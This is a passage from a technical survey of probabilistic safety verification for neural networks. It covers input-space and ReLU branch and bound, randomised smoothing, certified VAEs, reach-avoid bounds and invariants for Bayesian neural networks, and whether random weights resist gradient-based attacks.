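PROVEN, a method that Weng and colleagues published in 2019, gives a quick lower bound. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, describe how it works. Suppose the output is safe when it is positive, and linear bound propagation shows that

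f(x) ≥ a · x + b for every x in a region that contains the noise.

Then f(X) is positive whenever its linear lower bound, a · X + b, is positive. If X is Gaussian, a · X + b is a one-dimensional Gaussian variable, and a simple formula gives the probability that it is positive. If its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, this probability is about 0.977. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, the user also has to subtract the small probability that X falls outside the region where the linear bound holds. The network is safe with at least the resulting probability. PROVEN needs only one round of bound propagation, but it cannot determine whether the network is safe enough when the linear bound is too loose.

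### Splitting the input space

Boetius and colleagues tighten such bounds by branch and bound, the search over cases that complete verifiers also use. Their algorithm starts with one box that contains all possible inputs, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Compute an output range for each of them by bound propagation.
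3. If every output in a box is safe, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If every output is unsafe, subtract it from the upper bound.
4. Split each remaining box in two and return both halves to the undecided set.

For example, suppose f(x) = x, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and outputs up to 0.3 are safe. The first split gives [0, 0.5], which is undecided, and [0.5, 1], which is unsafe, so the upper bound falls to 0.5. Splitting [0, 0.5] gives a safe half, [0, 0.25], which raises the lower bound to 0.25. The next split lowers the upper bound to 0.375. The true probability, 0.3, always lies between the bounds, and each split halves the gap.

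The gap is always the total probability of the undecided boxes. The boxes do not overlap, so the method needs no Bonferroni correction. It needs a formula for the probability of a box, which exists for independent inputs, mixtures and many other distributions. Correlated Gaussian inputs have no such formula, but the user can write them as a linear function of independent ones and add that function to the network as an extra first layer. The algorithm also handles statements that combine several probabilities, such as a requirement that women receive a positive decision at least 80% as often as men. For these, it refines the bounds on each probability until they are tight enough to decide whether the statement holds.

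Boetius and colleagues prove that both bounds converge to the true probability under four conditions. The output range must shrink to a point as a box does, the algorithm must eventually pick every box that has positive probability, it must keep splitting every input dimension, and the outputs must have zero probability of lying exactly on the boundary of S. The splitting rule used in their experiments does not meet the third condition, but a variant that periodically splits the longest side meets it and is about as fast. The method also does not account for rounding errors in the computed probabilities.

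They tested three of the five-input collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had verified, known as ACAS Xu, on an old desktop computer without a graphics processor. For one network, the algorithm bounded the probability of an unsafe output between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An earlier tool took almost nine hours to compute the exact value, 1.43%. On 125 other problems, where only two of the inputs varied, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average. A previous method, SpaceScanner, had needed 33 minutes on better hardware.

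These times depend strongly on the number of inputs. The undecided boxes lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which has one dimension fewer than the input space. Halving the width of these boxes roughly halves their total probability, but with d inputs it takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes to cover the boundary. For five inputs, halving the gap therefore takes about 16 times as much work. An hour allows 360 times as much work as ten seconds, which by this rule should narrow the gap by a factor of 4.4, as it did for the network above. For the other two networks, the gap narrowed by factors of 5 and 16.

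The algorithm took under 30 minutes to check a fairness requirement on income-prediction networks with up to seven inputs, but more than an hour with eight. Images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, far more than these networks.

### Splitting on ReLUs

Wang and Tsiotras's method, BaB-prob, picks a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative and considers the two cases separately, instead of splitting the input space. The ReLU is linear in each case. The method then applies the idea behind PROVEN to each case and adds up the results. Each result is the probability that several linear inequalities in X all hold. One is the condition that the output is safe, and the others specify which ReLUs are on or off.

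Once a case has no undecided ReLUs, the network is exactly linear in x and the upper and lower bounds coincide. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so the search ends after finitely many splits, at worst exponentially many. The search therefore gives an answer even when the true probability equals the required threshold, whereas splitting the input space might then never end.

The speed of BaB-prob depends on which ReLU it splits. One version splits ReLUs layer by layer, so the input to the chosen ReLU is already exactly linear and the split adds no looseness. The other scores each ReLU by how much splitting it should improve the bound, and picks the highest-scoring one whose split adds little looseness.

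In the tests, Wang and Tsiotras added Gaussian noise to a correctly classified input and checked whether the network stayed correct with probability at least 0.95. The table gives the percentage of problems each method settled within two minutes. Input splitting is the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob, by layer | BaB-prob, by score |
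|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizenn | 4 | 20.0 | 100 | 95.0 | 81.7 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2 | 92.5 | 48.4 | 47.9 |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 35.3 | 41.5 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 units | 784 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 100 | 86.7 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | 784 | 23.3 | 0 | 53.3 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 16.7 | 0 | 36.7 | 70.0 |

Input splitting works best with four or five inputs, and BaB-prob works best with thirty or more. On the six-layer MNIST network, BaB-prob averaged 6 seconds when it worked by layer, compared with 92 seconds for input splitting.

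This comparison has a serious weakness, because BaB-prob's certificates are statistical, while those from input splitting always hold. The cases in BaB-prob are regions with slanted sides, whose probabilities have no simple formula. Boetius and colleagues had given this as the main obstacle to splitting on ReLUs. In practice, Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probabilities from random samples, with confidence above 0.9999 for nearly all problems. Running the network on randomly sampled inputs gives the same kind of guarantee much more simply. About 50,000 runs are enough to find the probability of a safe output to within 0.01 at that confidence, whatever the size of the network. BaB-prob would offer more than sampling if it computed the probabilities exactly. For Gaussian noise this may be feasible when a case has few inequalities, because the integral then has only one dimension per inequality.

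### Using samples to place the cuts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, return to dividing the input space into boxes but choose the cuts more carefully. Halving every box ignores where the safety boundary lies and can split a large safe region into many small boxes.

Their algorithm takes the undecided box with the highest probability, samples points in it and runs the network on them. If it finds both safe and unsafe points, it draws more and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the boundary of S. It then fits a regression tree to the points. A regression tree predicts a value by repeatedly cutting the space at a threshold on one input, so each leaf is a box. CROWN checks every leaf, and the undecided ones go back into the queue. The samples only affect where the cuts fall, so an unlucky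 sample slows the search but doesn't make the bounds wrong.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the gap between the bounds was 0.015 to 0.076 after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier tool that works only for ReLU networks, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 after 145 to 747 seconds. Both methods set aside regions with a probability below 10⁻⁵, so a gap of 0.076 means at least 7,600 undecided boxes remained.

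Li and colleagues also compared their method with branch and bound on networks with smooth activation functions. After up to 30 minutes, branch and bound left gaps of 0.016 to 0.232, while their method left gaps of 0.014 to 0.078 and always finished earlier. However, the branch and bound they tested always cuts the longest side of a box, and Boetius and colleagues had found that a different rule works better in practice. The experiment shows that placing cuts near the boundary helps, but not that regression trees beat the best version of input splitting.

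More inputs are still a problem. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gaps ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. We learn little about safety from a gap of 0.65, although ProbStar's gap for the same problem was 0.72. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case.

### Why these bounds converge

The weight-box bounds of Wicker and colleagues are not guaranteed to converge to P_safe, partly because their method discards the boxes it cannot classify instead of splitting them.

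Covering the whole weight space with ever smaller boxes, and splitting T as well, would converge in principle, but the weight space has too many dimensions for this to be practical. A collision-avoidance network with five inputs can easily have more than a thousand weights. By the rule above, halving the gap would take 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, which is 16 for five inputs and more than 10³⁰⁰ for a thousand weights. Boetius and colleagues restrict their method to fixed weights for this reason.

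Splitting on ReLUs would not solve the problem either, because fixing every ReLU as active or inactive can still leave products of unknown weights. For example, w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) becomes w₁w₂x when the ReLU is active, and the linear bounds on this product are exact only if the weight intervals shrink as well.

### Randomised smoothing

Unlike the measures above, randomised smoothing accounts for an attacker, and it uses random noise as a defence. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) traces it to three papers from 2019, including one by Cohen and colleagues. The system makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise to each, classifies them with an ordinary network, and returns the class with the most votes. The noise makes the system a stochastic neural network, and the vote is its averaged decision.

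Suppose the noise in each input value has standard deviation σ, and class A gets a share p > 1/2 of the votes at x. The attacker then moves the input by a vector of length r. To find how far A's share can fall, we can look for the worst classifier consistent with p.

Before the attack, the noisy input follows a Gaussian centred on x. Afterwards it follows the same Gaussian, shifted by r. Let t be the distance of a noisy input from x, measured along the direction of the attack. The ratio of the new density to the old one at that input is

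exp( (2rt − r²) / 2σ² ),

which depends only on t and grows with it. In the worst case, the classifier gives the label A where this ratio is lowest, so that A loses as many votes as possible. It therefore predicts A exactly when t is below some cutoff. Any other region with the same share p before the attack would replace some points with others that have a higher ratio, and so would keep more votes after it.

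Before the attack, t has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so a share of p puts the cutoff at σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian function Φ. The attack raises the mean of t to r. The share of votes for A is then at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This stays above 1/2, and A still wins, as long as

r < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. The radius measures the overall length of the change, so if an attacker changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by the same amount, 0.64 corresponds to about 0.023 per pixel.

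The derivation uses nothing about the network except p, so it works for networks that are far too large for bound propagation. But p has to be estimated by sampling, which makes the certificate statistical and limits the radius. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the label A, then p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.60. Ten times as many copies would increase the radius only to 1.91.

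The formula for the remaining share is also a lower bound on the pointwise safety probability. In the example, if an attacker can move the input by 0.25, A still has a probability of at least 0.78 under a single draw of the noise. The formula gives no bound on P_safe, where the attacker sees the noise first. Suppose the input is a single number, and the classifier errs on a stripe of width 0.01 in every interval of length 0.1. With σ = 0.5, about 90% of the votes are correct at every input, so the certified radius is 0.64. An attacker who knows the noise can always reach a stripe by moving the input less than 0.05, so P_safe is 0 for any attacker who can move it that far.

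Jin and colleagues study a vote that draws random weights as well as random noise. They compute its radius as

σ √( −2 ln(1 − (√p − √p′)²) ),

where p′ is the share of the runner-up. For σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1, this gives 0.51. The larger radius of 0.64 is valid here too. If the weights are independent of the noise, averaging over them gives each noisy input a probability of getting the label A, where a fixed network gives 0 or 1. The worst case for a given p is still the classifier with a single cutoff. Adding random weights therefore does not weaken the smoothing certificate, although it may change p.

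### Random weights, random inputs and an attacker

A system may face all three at once. A camera image varies by chance, an attacker alters it slightly, and the network's weights come from a posterior. If the attacker sees the weights, the natural measure is

Prob over w ~ q and X ( f^w(x) ∈ S(X) for every x in T(X) ),

where T(X) contains the inputs that the attacker can reach from X, and S(X) contains the acceptable outputs for X. This is the average of P_safe over natural inputs. (The general formulation of Berrada and colleagues, which allows sets of input distributions, can also describe noise and an attacker together, but for outputs averaged over the weights.)

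A verifier can bound this measure from below using boxes. It takes a box of weights and a box of natural inputs, widens the input box by the attacker's limit, and checks that every output is safe. If the check succeeds and the weights are independent of X, the product of the two boxes' probabilities counts towards the bound.

For example, let f^w(x) = wx, where w has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and let X be uniform between 0 and 1. The attacker can change X by up to 0.1, and outputs up to 1.2 are safe. If w is between 0 and 1.2 and X is at most 0.9, the attacker can raise X to at most 1.0, so the output is at most 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2 and is safe. These ranges have probabilities 0.977 and 0.9, and their product gives a lower bound of 0.88. For w between 0 and 1.09, all values of X are safe, and including them raises the bound to 0.96. The true value is about 0.99.

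In a real network, the weights would contribute nearly all the dimensions, so this approach has the same limits as weight boxes for P_safe. Sampling is more practical and works as it does for P_safe, except that the user draws a natural input with each weight vector and verifies the network on the region around that input.

### Randomness inside the network

There are fewer random dimensions when only one layer is random, as in a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder turns an input into a Gaussian distribution over short codes. The network draws a code from this distribution, and the decoder turns it into an output without further randomness. Engineers use VAEs, for instance, to estimate how a radio channel distorts a signal.

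Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, train VAEs to resist an attacker who alters the input. Their method, CIVET, aims to guarantee that for every input in T, the error stays below a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. The attacker chooses the input before the network draws the code, so the guarantee bounds the pointwise safety probability.

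Xu and colleagues look for a box of codes that has probability at least 1 − δ under every distribution the encoder can produce from T. They then bound the decoder's largest error over this box. Whatever input the attacker chooses, the error is therefore no larger than this bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The decoder is an ordinary network, so interval propagation is enough to compute the bound. The whole calculation is differentiable, so training can lower the bound by adjusting the encoder and decoder together.

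Suppose the code is a single number, and for inputs in T the encoder gives it a mean between 0.1 and 0.3 and a standard deviation between 0.4 and 0.5. The box from −0.8 to 1.2 has probability at least 0.95 under all these distributions. With 32 independent code values, each interval would need a probability of about 0.998 for the whole box to reach 0.95. That takes a margin of about 3.2 standard deviations on each side of the mean, while a network with a million random weights would need more than 5.

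A slightly wider box would also protect against an attacker who sees the draw. The network computes the code as the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number e, and e is between −1.96 and 1.96 with probability 0.95. For any such e, every input in T gives a code between 0.1 − 0.98 = −0.88 and 0.3 + 0.98 = 1.28. If the decoder's error is acceptable on that whole interval, P_safe is at least 0.95. The narrower box contains the codes for every input in T only when e is between −1.8 and 1.8, which lowers the bound on P_safe to 0.93.

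## Safety over many time steps in control

A controller uses its network repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. For example, an aircraft that climbs slightly too slowly at one step starts the next in a slightly worse position. The collision-avoidance study with 1.8 million regions checked each advisory separately, so it does not show where a sequence of advisories would take the aircraft.

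A BNN can have two roles in such a loop. As a policy, it chooses an action in each state. As a model, it predicts the next state from the current state and action, which is useful when engineers have data about a system but no equations for it. In both cases, safety now concerns a whole trajectory of states x₀, x₁, …, x_N. If the weights stay the same throughout, P_safe becomes

Prob over w ~ q ( x₀, …, x_N all lie in S, for every x₀ in T ),

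where T contains the possible starting states and S the safe states.

### Drawing the weights once or at every step

Suppose a network drawn from q is safe at any given step with probability 0.99. If the system draws new weights independently at every step, the probability that all of the first 100 steps are safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If it draws the weights once, and 99% of networks are safe for all 100 steps, the probability stays at 0.99. But if different networks fail at different steps, the probability with a single draw can be anywhere from 0 to 0.99.

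A single draw can also be much more dangerous than repeated ones. Let x_{k+1} = x_k + w, where w has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The state starts at 0 and is safe between −3 and 3. With a fresh w at every step, the deviations mostly cancel. After 100 steps the state has a standard deviation of 1, and it stays safe throughout with probability above 0.99. If a single w is reused at every step, the deviations add up to 100w, so the trajectory is safe only if w is between −0.03 and 0.03, which has probability 0.24.

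When the BNN is a policy, its designer decides how often to draw new weights. If the BNN instead models the system being controlled, the real dynamics are unknown but usually the same at every step. Drawing the weights once per trajectory represents this uncertainty. Redrawing them at every step treats it as noise that averages out over time, so the computed safety probability can be far too high, as in this example.

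### Reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a BNN as a model. A given policy chooses the action u_k, and the next state is

x_{k+1} = f^w(x_k, u_k) + v_k,

where v_k is Gaussian noise. The system should reach a goal region G within N steps and stay in a safe region S until then. For a starting state x₀, the reach-avoid probability is

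Prob ( for some k ≤ N, x_k ∈ G and x_j ∈ S for every j < k ).

The longer journal version, *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023), states explicitly that the model draws new weights at every step. The next state then depends on the past only through the current state, so the probability can be computed backwards in time. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. At the last step, V_N(x) is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. At earlier steps,

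V_k(x) = 1 if x ∈ G,
V_k(x) = E[ V_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) | x_k = x ] if x ∈ S,

and V_k(x) = 0 in unsafe states. V₀(x₀) is the reach-avoid probability. With a single draw, this recursion would fail, because earlier states would carry information about the weights.

The average has no simple formula, so Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into small cells and compute a lower bound K_k(c) that holds for every state in cell c. The last step again has bounds of 1 for goal cells and 0 for the others. For each earlier step and each safe cell, the algorithm does the following:

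1. Choose a threshold v, such as the highest bound that any nearby cell has at the next step.
2. Draw weight vectors from q and build a weight box around each.
3. Propagate the cell, the policy's possible actions in it and the weight box through the BNN, then widen the output range by ε on each side to allow for noise.
4. Keep the box if every cell that this range touches has a bound of at least v at the next step.
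5. Set K_k(c) to v · ηⁿ times the total probability of the kept boxes. Here n is the number of state variables, and η is the probability that the noise in one of them is at most ε.

For example, suppose there is no noise, cell B is one step from the goal, and cell A is two steps away. If the kept boxes for B have probability 0.95, the bound for B is 0.95. If boxes with probability 0.9 lead from A into B, the bound for A is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A box whose output range overlaps both B and a corner of an obstacle adds nothing to the bound, even if nearly all of the range lies in B.

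Each box of weights that is kept must work for every state in the cell, so each step uses a lower bound on P_safe with the cell as the input region. The final guarantee is pointwise, meaning that it holds for each starting state separately, and the weights that succeed may differ between states.

The noise factor ηⁿ also lowers the bound at every step. The papers set η = 0.99, which gives a factor of 0.961 for four state variables. After 50 steps, the bound cannot exceed about 0.13, even if every network in q is safe. Widening ε from 2.6 to 3.9 standard deviations of the noise would raise that limit to 0.98, but the wider output ranges would make boxes harder to keep.

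### Certified and simulated success

The 2021 experiments include a car, a hovercraft and a puck that slides on a plane, each with three to five state variables. Every BNN has one hidden layer of 64 units. The table compares the average certified bound with the success rate in 100 simulated runs from the same cells, all close to the goal.

| System | Simulated, original policy | Certified | Simulated, improved policy | Certified |
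|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Car | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Wicker and colleagues trained the policy to raise the certified bound. This brought the bound closer to the simulated rate in every case, and for the puck it also made the policy more successful. The bounds can be much looser further from the goal. In a version with an obstacle, the states directly behind it had a bound of 0, although simulated runs passed the obstacle safely.

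In the journal version, the puck has to avoid obstacles in three different layouts. The BNN has 50 hidden units and a posterior from HMC. For each cell and step, the algorithm tries 100 actions and keeps the one with the highest bound. This raised the average bound over the state space from about 0.2 to between 0.60 and 0.79.

These averages do not quite fit the stated noise factor. In the first layout, the improved policy has an average bound of 0.789, and 80.8% of the cells have a bound above zero. With that factor, no bound outside the goal can exceed 0.961. Goal cells count as 1, but they make up at most 21.2% of all cells, because the original policy's average was 0.212. The new average should therefore be at most 0.785, even if every other certified cell were one step from the goal. The experiments may have used a milder noise factor or none at all. The box probabilities are also worth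 checking, because the method takes its weight boxes from the 2020 paper, and Batten and colleagues found an error in that paper's code.

Certifying 50 steps took about 6 hours on 90 processor cores, and finding the best actions took 8 hours. For two of the layouts, the policy's grid has 35 × 35 × 5 × 5 = 30,625 cells. If the certification uses the same grid, it has to compute bounds for about 1.5 million combinations of cell and step, which takes a little over one second of processor time each.

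As with splitting an input space, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twelve state variables with ten intervals each give a trillion cells. The 2021 paper also reports results for a simulated robot car with 23 state variables and two actions, but only for one step. The certified property is that the next action does not move the car away from its goal.

Deeper models had looser bounds. With 12 units per layer, the average bound fell from 0.811 for one hidden layer to 0.621 for three. Drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer bound to 0.867 but took 1.5 times the computing time. Much of the drop therefore came from using too few samples.

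Variational inference gave the original policy in the first layout an average bound of 0.399, compared with 0.212 for HMC. Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher bound to variational inference underestimating uncertainty. Its model was 5 to 10 times less uncertain than the one from HMC. A higher bound from an overconfident posterior is not evidence that the real puck is safer. Redrawing the weights at every step adds a separate error that a better posterior would not remove.

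### Sets that the system never leaves

Another way to verify a trajectory is to start from the initial states and propagate the set of possible states forward. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) describes how these sets become looser as the number of steps grows, which makes long horizons hard to verify. Its remedy for ordinary networks is to train the controller in stages, each adding one step to the verified horizon.

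A positive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe forever, so there is no need to follow it step by step. The proof is by induction: the first state is in the set, and whenever one state is in the set, so is the next.

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) apply this to a BNN that acts as the policy of a system with known, deterministic dynamics. They point out that even a safety probability of 99.9% is too low for a fleet of millions of vehicles. Gaussian weights usually leave some chance of an unsafe action, so the paper restricts each weight to within ε of its mean and requires the invariant to hold for every combination of weights within these limits.

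For example, let x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, and let the policy be u_t = −w x_t, where w has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. The next state is (1 − w)x_t. Restricting w to within two standard deviations of its mean keeps it between 0.5 and 1.5, so the state at least halves in size at each step. A state that starts between −0.6 and 0.6 therefore stays there, which makes this interval a positive invariant. Without this restriction, w can be 2.5. A system that keeps this weight multiplies the size of the state by 1.5 at every step and eventually becomes unsafe.

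For real networks, Lechner and colleagues train a second network, g, whose weights are fixed rather than random, and take the set of states where g(x) ≥ 0 as the candidate invariant. Training pushes g above zero on starting states and below zero on unsafe ones. A solver then searches for a counterexample: a starting state outside the set, an unsafe state inside it, or a state in the set that some weights in the box would take outside it. If the solver finds one, the algorithm adds it to the training data and trains g again. If the solver proves that none exists, the set is invariant. The algorithm starts with a small ε and increases it until the search fails or runs out of time.

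The solver uses mixed-integer linear programming, which works here because Lechner and colleagues eliminate the products of unknown weights and activations. Suppose a unit has inputs zⱼ from ReLUs, which are never negative, and each weight lies within ε of its mean Mⱼ. Leaving out the bias, the weighted sum can take any value from

Σⱼ (Mⱼ − ε) zⱼ to Σⱼ (Mⱼ + ε) zⱼ.

Both limits are linear in z because Mⱼ and ε are constants. The solver can treat the sum as an unknown between these limits and leave out the weights. In the first layer, where inputs may be negative, the method splits each input into a positive and a negative part. The encoding is exact because every unit has its own weights and can reach any value in its range regardless of the others, so for a single weight box this check is both sound and complete, while IBP is only sound.

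The tests cover an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum and an agent that avoids an approaching intruder. Each system has two or three state variables. The policies have one hidden layer of 16 units, and either all the weights are random or only those of the output layer are. The table gives the width, in standard deviations, of the widest box that the method proved safe. The values in the last column follow from these widths and the network sizes if the weights and biases are independent Gaussians.

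| System | Random weights | Safe box | Time (seconds) | Probability of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 17 | ±2 | 760 | 0.45 |
| Linear system | 65 | ±0.5 | 96 | 8 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Pendulum | 17 | ±2 | 40 | 0.45 |
| Pendulum | 65 | ±1.5 | 877 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Collision avoidance | 51 | ±2 | 154 | 0.09 |
| Collision avoidance | 115 | ±1.5 | 225 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

(The paper's definitions for collision avoidance must contain a misprint, since some of the starting states count as collisions.)

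Without training on counterexamples, the method proved only one of the six policies safe, for a box of ±0.2. The results above also use simulated trajectories to give g a better starting point. Without these trajectories, the method found no invariant for collision avoidance.

The published algorithm returns "unsafe" when time runs out, but this result should be read as "undecided" because the search can fail even when the system is safe. A better solver would settle more cases, but *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system with a ReLU controller ever reaches a given set of states, even when the system around the controller is trivial.

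Newer work on deterministic systems combines training and verification. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) trains a barrier certificate, a function that separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. The training loss covers whole sets of states instead of sampled points, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid, without a separate verification step.

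### What truncating the posterior costs

The last column of the table shows how little of the original BNN these proofs cover. For the pendulum policy with 17 random weights, the original BNN is provably safe forever with probability at least 0.45 if the weights are drawn once. If they are drawn again at every step, this lower bound falls to 0.0004 after ten steps. For the policies in which every weight is random, the bound is close to zero from the start.

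Lechner and colleagues guarantee that every trajectory is safe by deploying the truncated BNN, which redraws any weights outside the box. The guarantee applies whether the system draws weights once or at each step, because the invariant holds for any sequence of weights from the box. Rejecting whole weight vectors would be slow, taking about 14 million attempts per accepted draw for the larger collision-avoidance network. Redrawing only the weights outside their intervals gives the same distribution when the weights are independent, and takes fewer than three attempts per weight even for a box of ±0.5.

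Truncating the weight distributions is legitimate for a policy because the designer is free to choose the controller, and the truncated BNN is a different controller with a proof of safety. But truncation reduces the uncertainty that the BNN was supposed to represent. Truncating at two standard deviations lowers each weight's standard deviation by 12%, at 1.5 by 26%, and at 0.5 by 72%. At 0.5, the BNN is already close to an ordinary network with its weights fixed at their means, which would be easier to verify. Truncation also weakens the signal of a warning system that relies on disagreement between sampled networks.

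Some randomness is still useful during training, when a policy has to try different actions to improve. Lechner and colleagues suggest drawing the policies used for this exploration from the safe box. As in *SafeAdapt*, each update keeps the mean weights within the old box, and the algorithm then looks for a new safe box around them.

Truncating a BNN that models the world is much harder to justify. A designer can reject weights for a controller, but cannot stop the real system from following a law that the truncated posterior excludes, so the excluded probability has to count as possible failure. With the boxes in the table, the guarantee would then be at most 0.45.

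The safety guarantee also depends on the equations of motion, which Lechner and colleagues assume are exact and free of noise. They leave random disturbances to future work. Gaussian noise would rule out this kind of guarantee for a bounded safe set, because the system would have at least a fixed positive chance of leaving the set at every step. If that chance were one in a million, the system would stay in the set for a million steps with probability of only about 0.37. A proof of safety over an infinite horizon therefore needs disturbances with a known bound.

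### Unknown systems that follow one law

Some later methods treat the unknown system as a single draw from the posterior. They use Bayesian models other than BNNs, but their way of handling time would also suit a BNN.

*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* uses a Gaussian process to learn a system's stored energy. It then constructs one set that is likely to contain the true energy function, which determines where the system is safe, and another that is likely to contain the true dynamics. A safety filter corrects the controller's actions so that the system stays safe for every energy function and dynamics in these sets. If the sets fail to contain the true energy function and dynamics with probabilities of at most 0.02 and 0.03, the system is safe with posterior probability of at least 0.95. This bound does not shrink with the number of steps,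 because safety at every step depends only on whether the sets contain the true energy function and dynamics.

Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, study systems whose full state is never observed. They draw possible systems from the posterior, construct one barrier certificate from these samples, and test it on further samples. If it passes, it is valid for the true system with high probability. The method resembles the statistical approach of testing sampled networks, but it uses a proof of safety for all time instead of a single-step check.

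In *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026) learn a distribution over a finite list of controllers, draw one and use it for the whole trajectory. Unknown parameters such as mass or friction differ between systems but stay fixed within each one, as with products from one factory. Their theorem bounds the expected cost on new systems, with high probability over the training data, but it does not bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. If every visit to an unsafe state adds at least c to the cost, Markov's inequality bounds that probability by the expected cost divided by c. For example, if the expected cost is 2 and c = 100, the probability is at most 2%.

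## Whether random weights make a network safer

A change to an image that fools one network may leave others unaffected, so a BNN that averages over many networks might resist attacks without any special training. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They treat natural inputs as points on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, and they consider attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, averaged over the posterior. Their argument has four steps:

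1. With unlimited data, a very wide network reaches zero loss everywhere on the surface, so the loss has no slope along it.
2. Any gradient that remains is perpendicular to the surface, and attacks exploit this part.
3. For every network with perpendicular gradient v, another network has the same outputs on the surface and gradient −v, because the data do not constrain the outputs off the surface.
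4. Both networks fit the data equally well. Under a prior that favours neither, they have the same posterior probability, and their gradients cancel.

The argument has two gaps. First, step 2 cannot be about the loss, because a smooth loss that is never negative has zero gradient wherever it equals zero, for each individual network. Step 2 does make sense for the network's output, which can have a steep slope even where its value is exactly right. Second, step 4 requires more than a partner for each network, since many networks with slope v could share a few partners with slope −v.

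### A proof for data in a linear subspace

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture and prove a version of it for the output. They assume that the data lie in a linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin, and that the BNN is infinitely wide and therefore a Gaussian process. In regression, its average prediction at x is

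Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs, the coefficients αᵢ depend on the data but not on x, and K is the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. For a fully connected network, K depends only on the dot products x·x, x·xᵢ and xᵢ·xᵢ.

When x moves a distance t in a direction v perpendicular to the subspace, x·xᵢ stays the same because v·xᵢ = 0, and x·x grows by only t² because v·x = 0. The average prediction therefore depends on t only through t², so its slope at the natural input (t = 0) is zero for any amount of training data. The prediction may still change after a larger step, when t² is no longer negligible.

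Under the exact posterior, the slopes cancel at any width if the first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variance. Reflecting these weights across the subspace changes neither the prior nor any output on the training data, so mirror-image networks have equal posterior probability.

Bortolussi and colleagues measured the slopes for data on a line in the plane. With 16 hidden units, the average slope perpendicular to the line was 0.056 for a BNN trained with HMC and 0.434 for an ordinary network. With 512 units, the values fell to 0.013 and 0.123. They attribute the decrease to width, but if the BNN's prior had the symmetry above, its remaining slopes must come from imperfect sampling of the posterior.

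### Why the theorem does not bound P_safe

The theorem applies to the averaged prediction. Bortolussi and colleagues note that the variance of the perpendicular slope generally does not vanish, so the individual sampled networks can still all be vulnerable.

A linear example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose inputs have 101 values, but only x₁ varies in the training data and the other 100 are always zero, like the border pixels of MNIST images. The network is

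f^w(x) = x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₁x₁₀₁.

The data contain no information about the weights shown, so each keeps its prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At a test input with x₁ = 1, the attacker may change each of the other 100 values by up to 0.1, and outputs between 0.9 and 1.1 are safe. The averaged prediction is 1 for every input in T, so it is perfectly robust. But an attacker who sees the weights can match the sign of each change to its weight, which typically shifts the output by about 8, so P_safe is practically zero. If the attacker must choose the changes before the weights are drawn, raising all 100 values by 0.1 still leaves the output safe with probability only 0.08.

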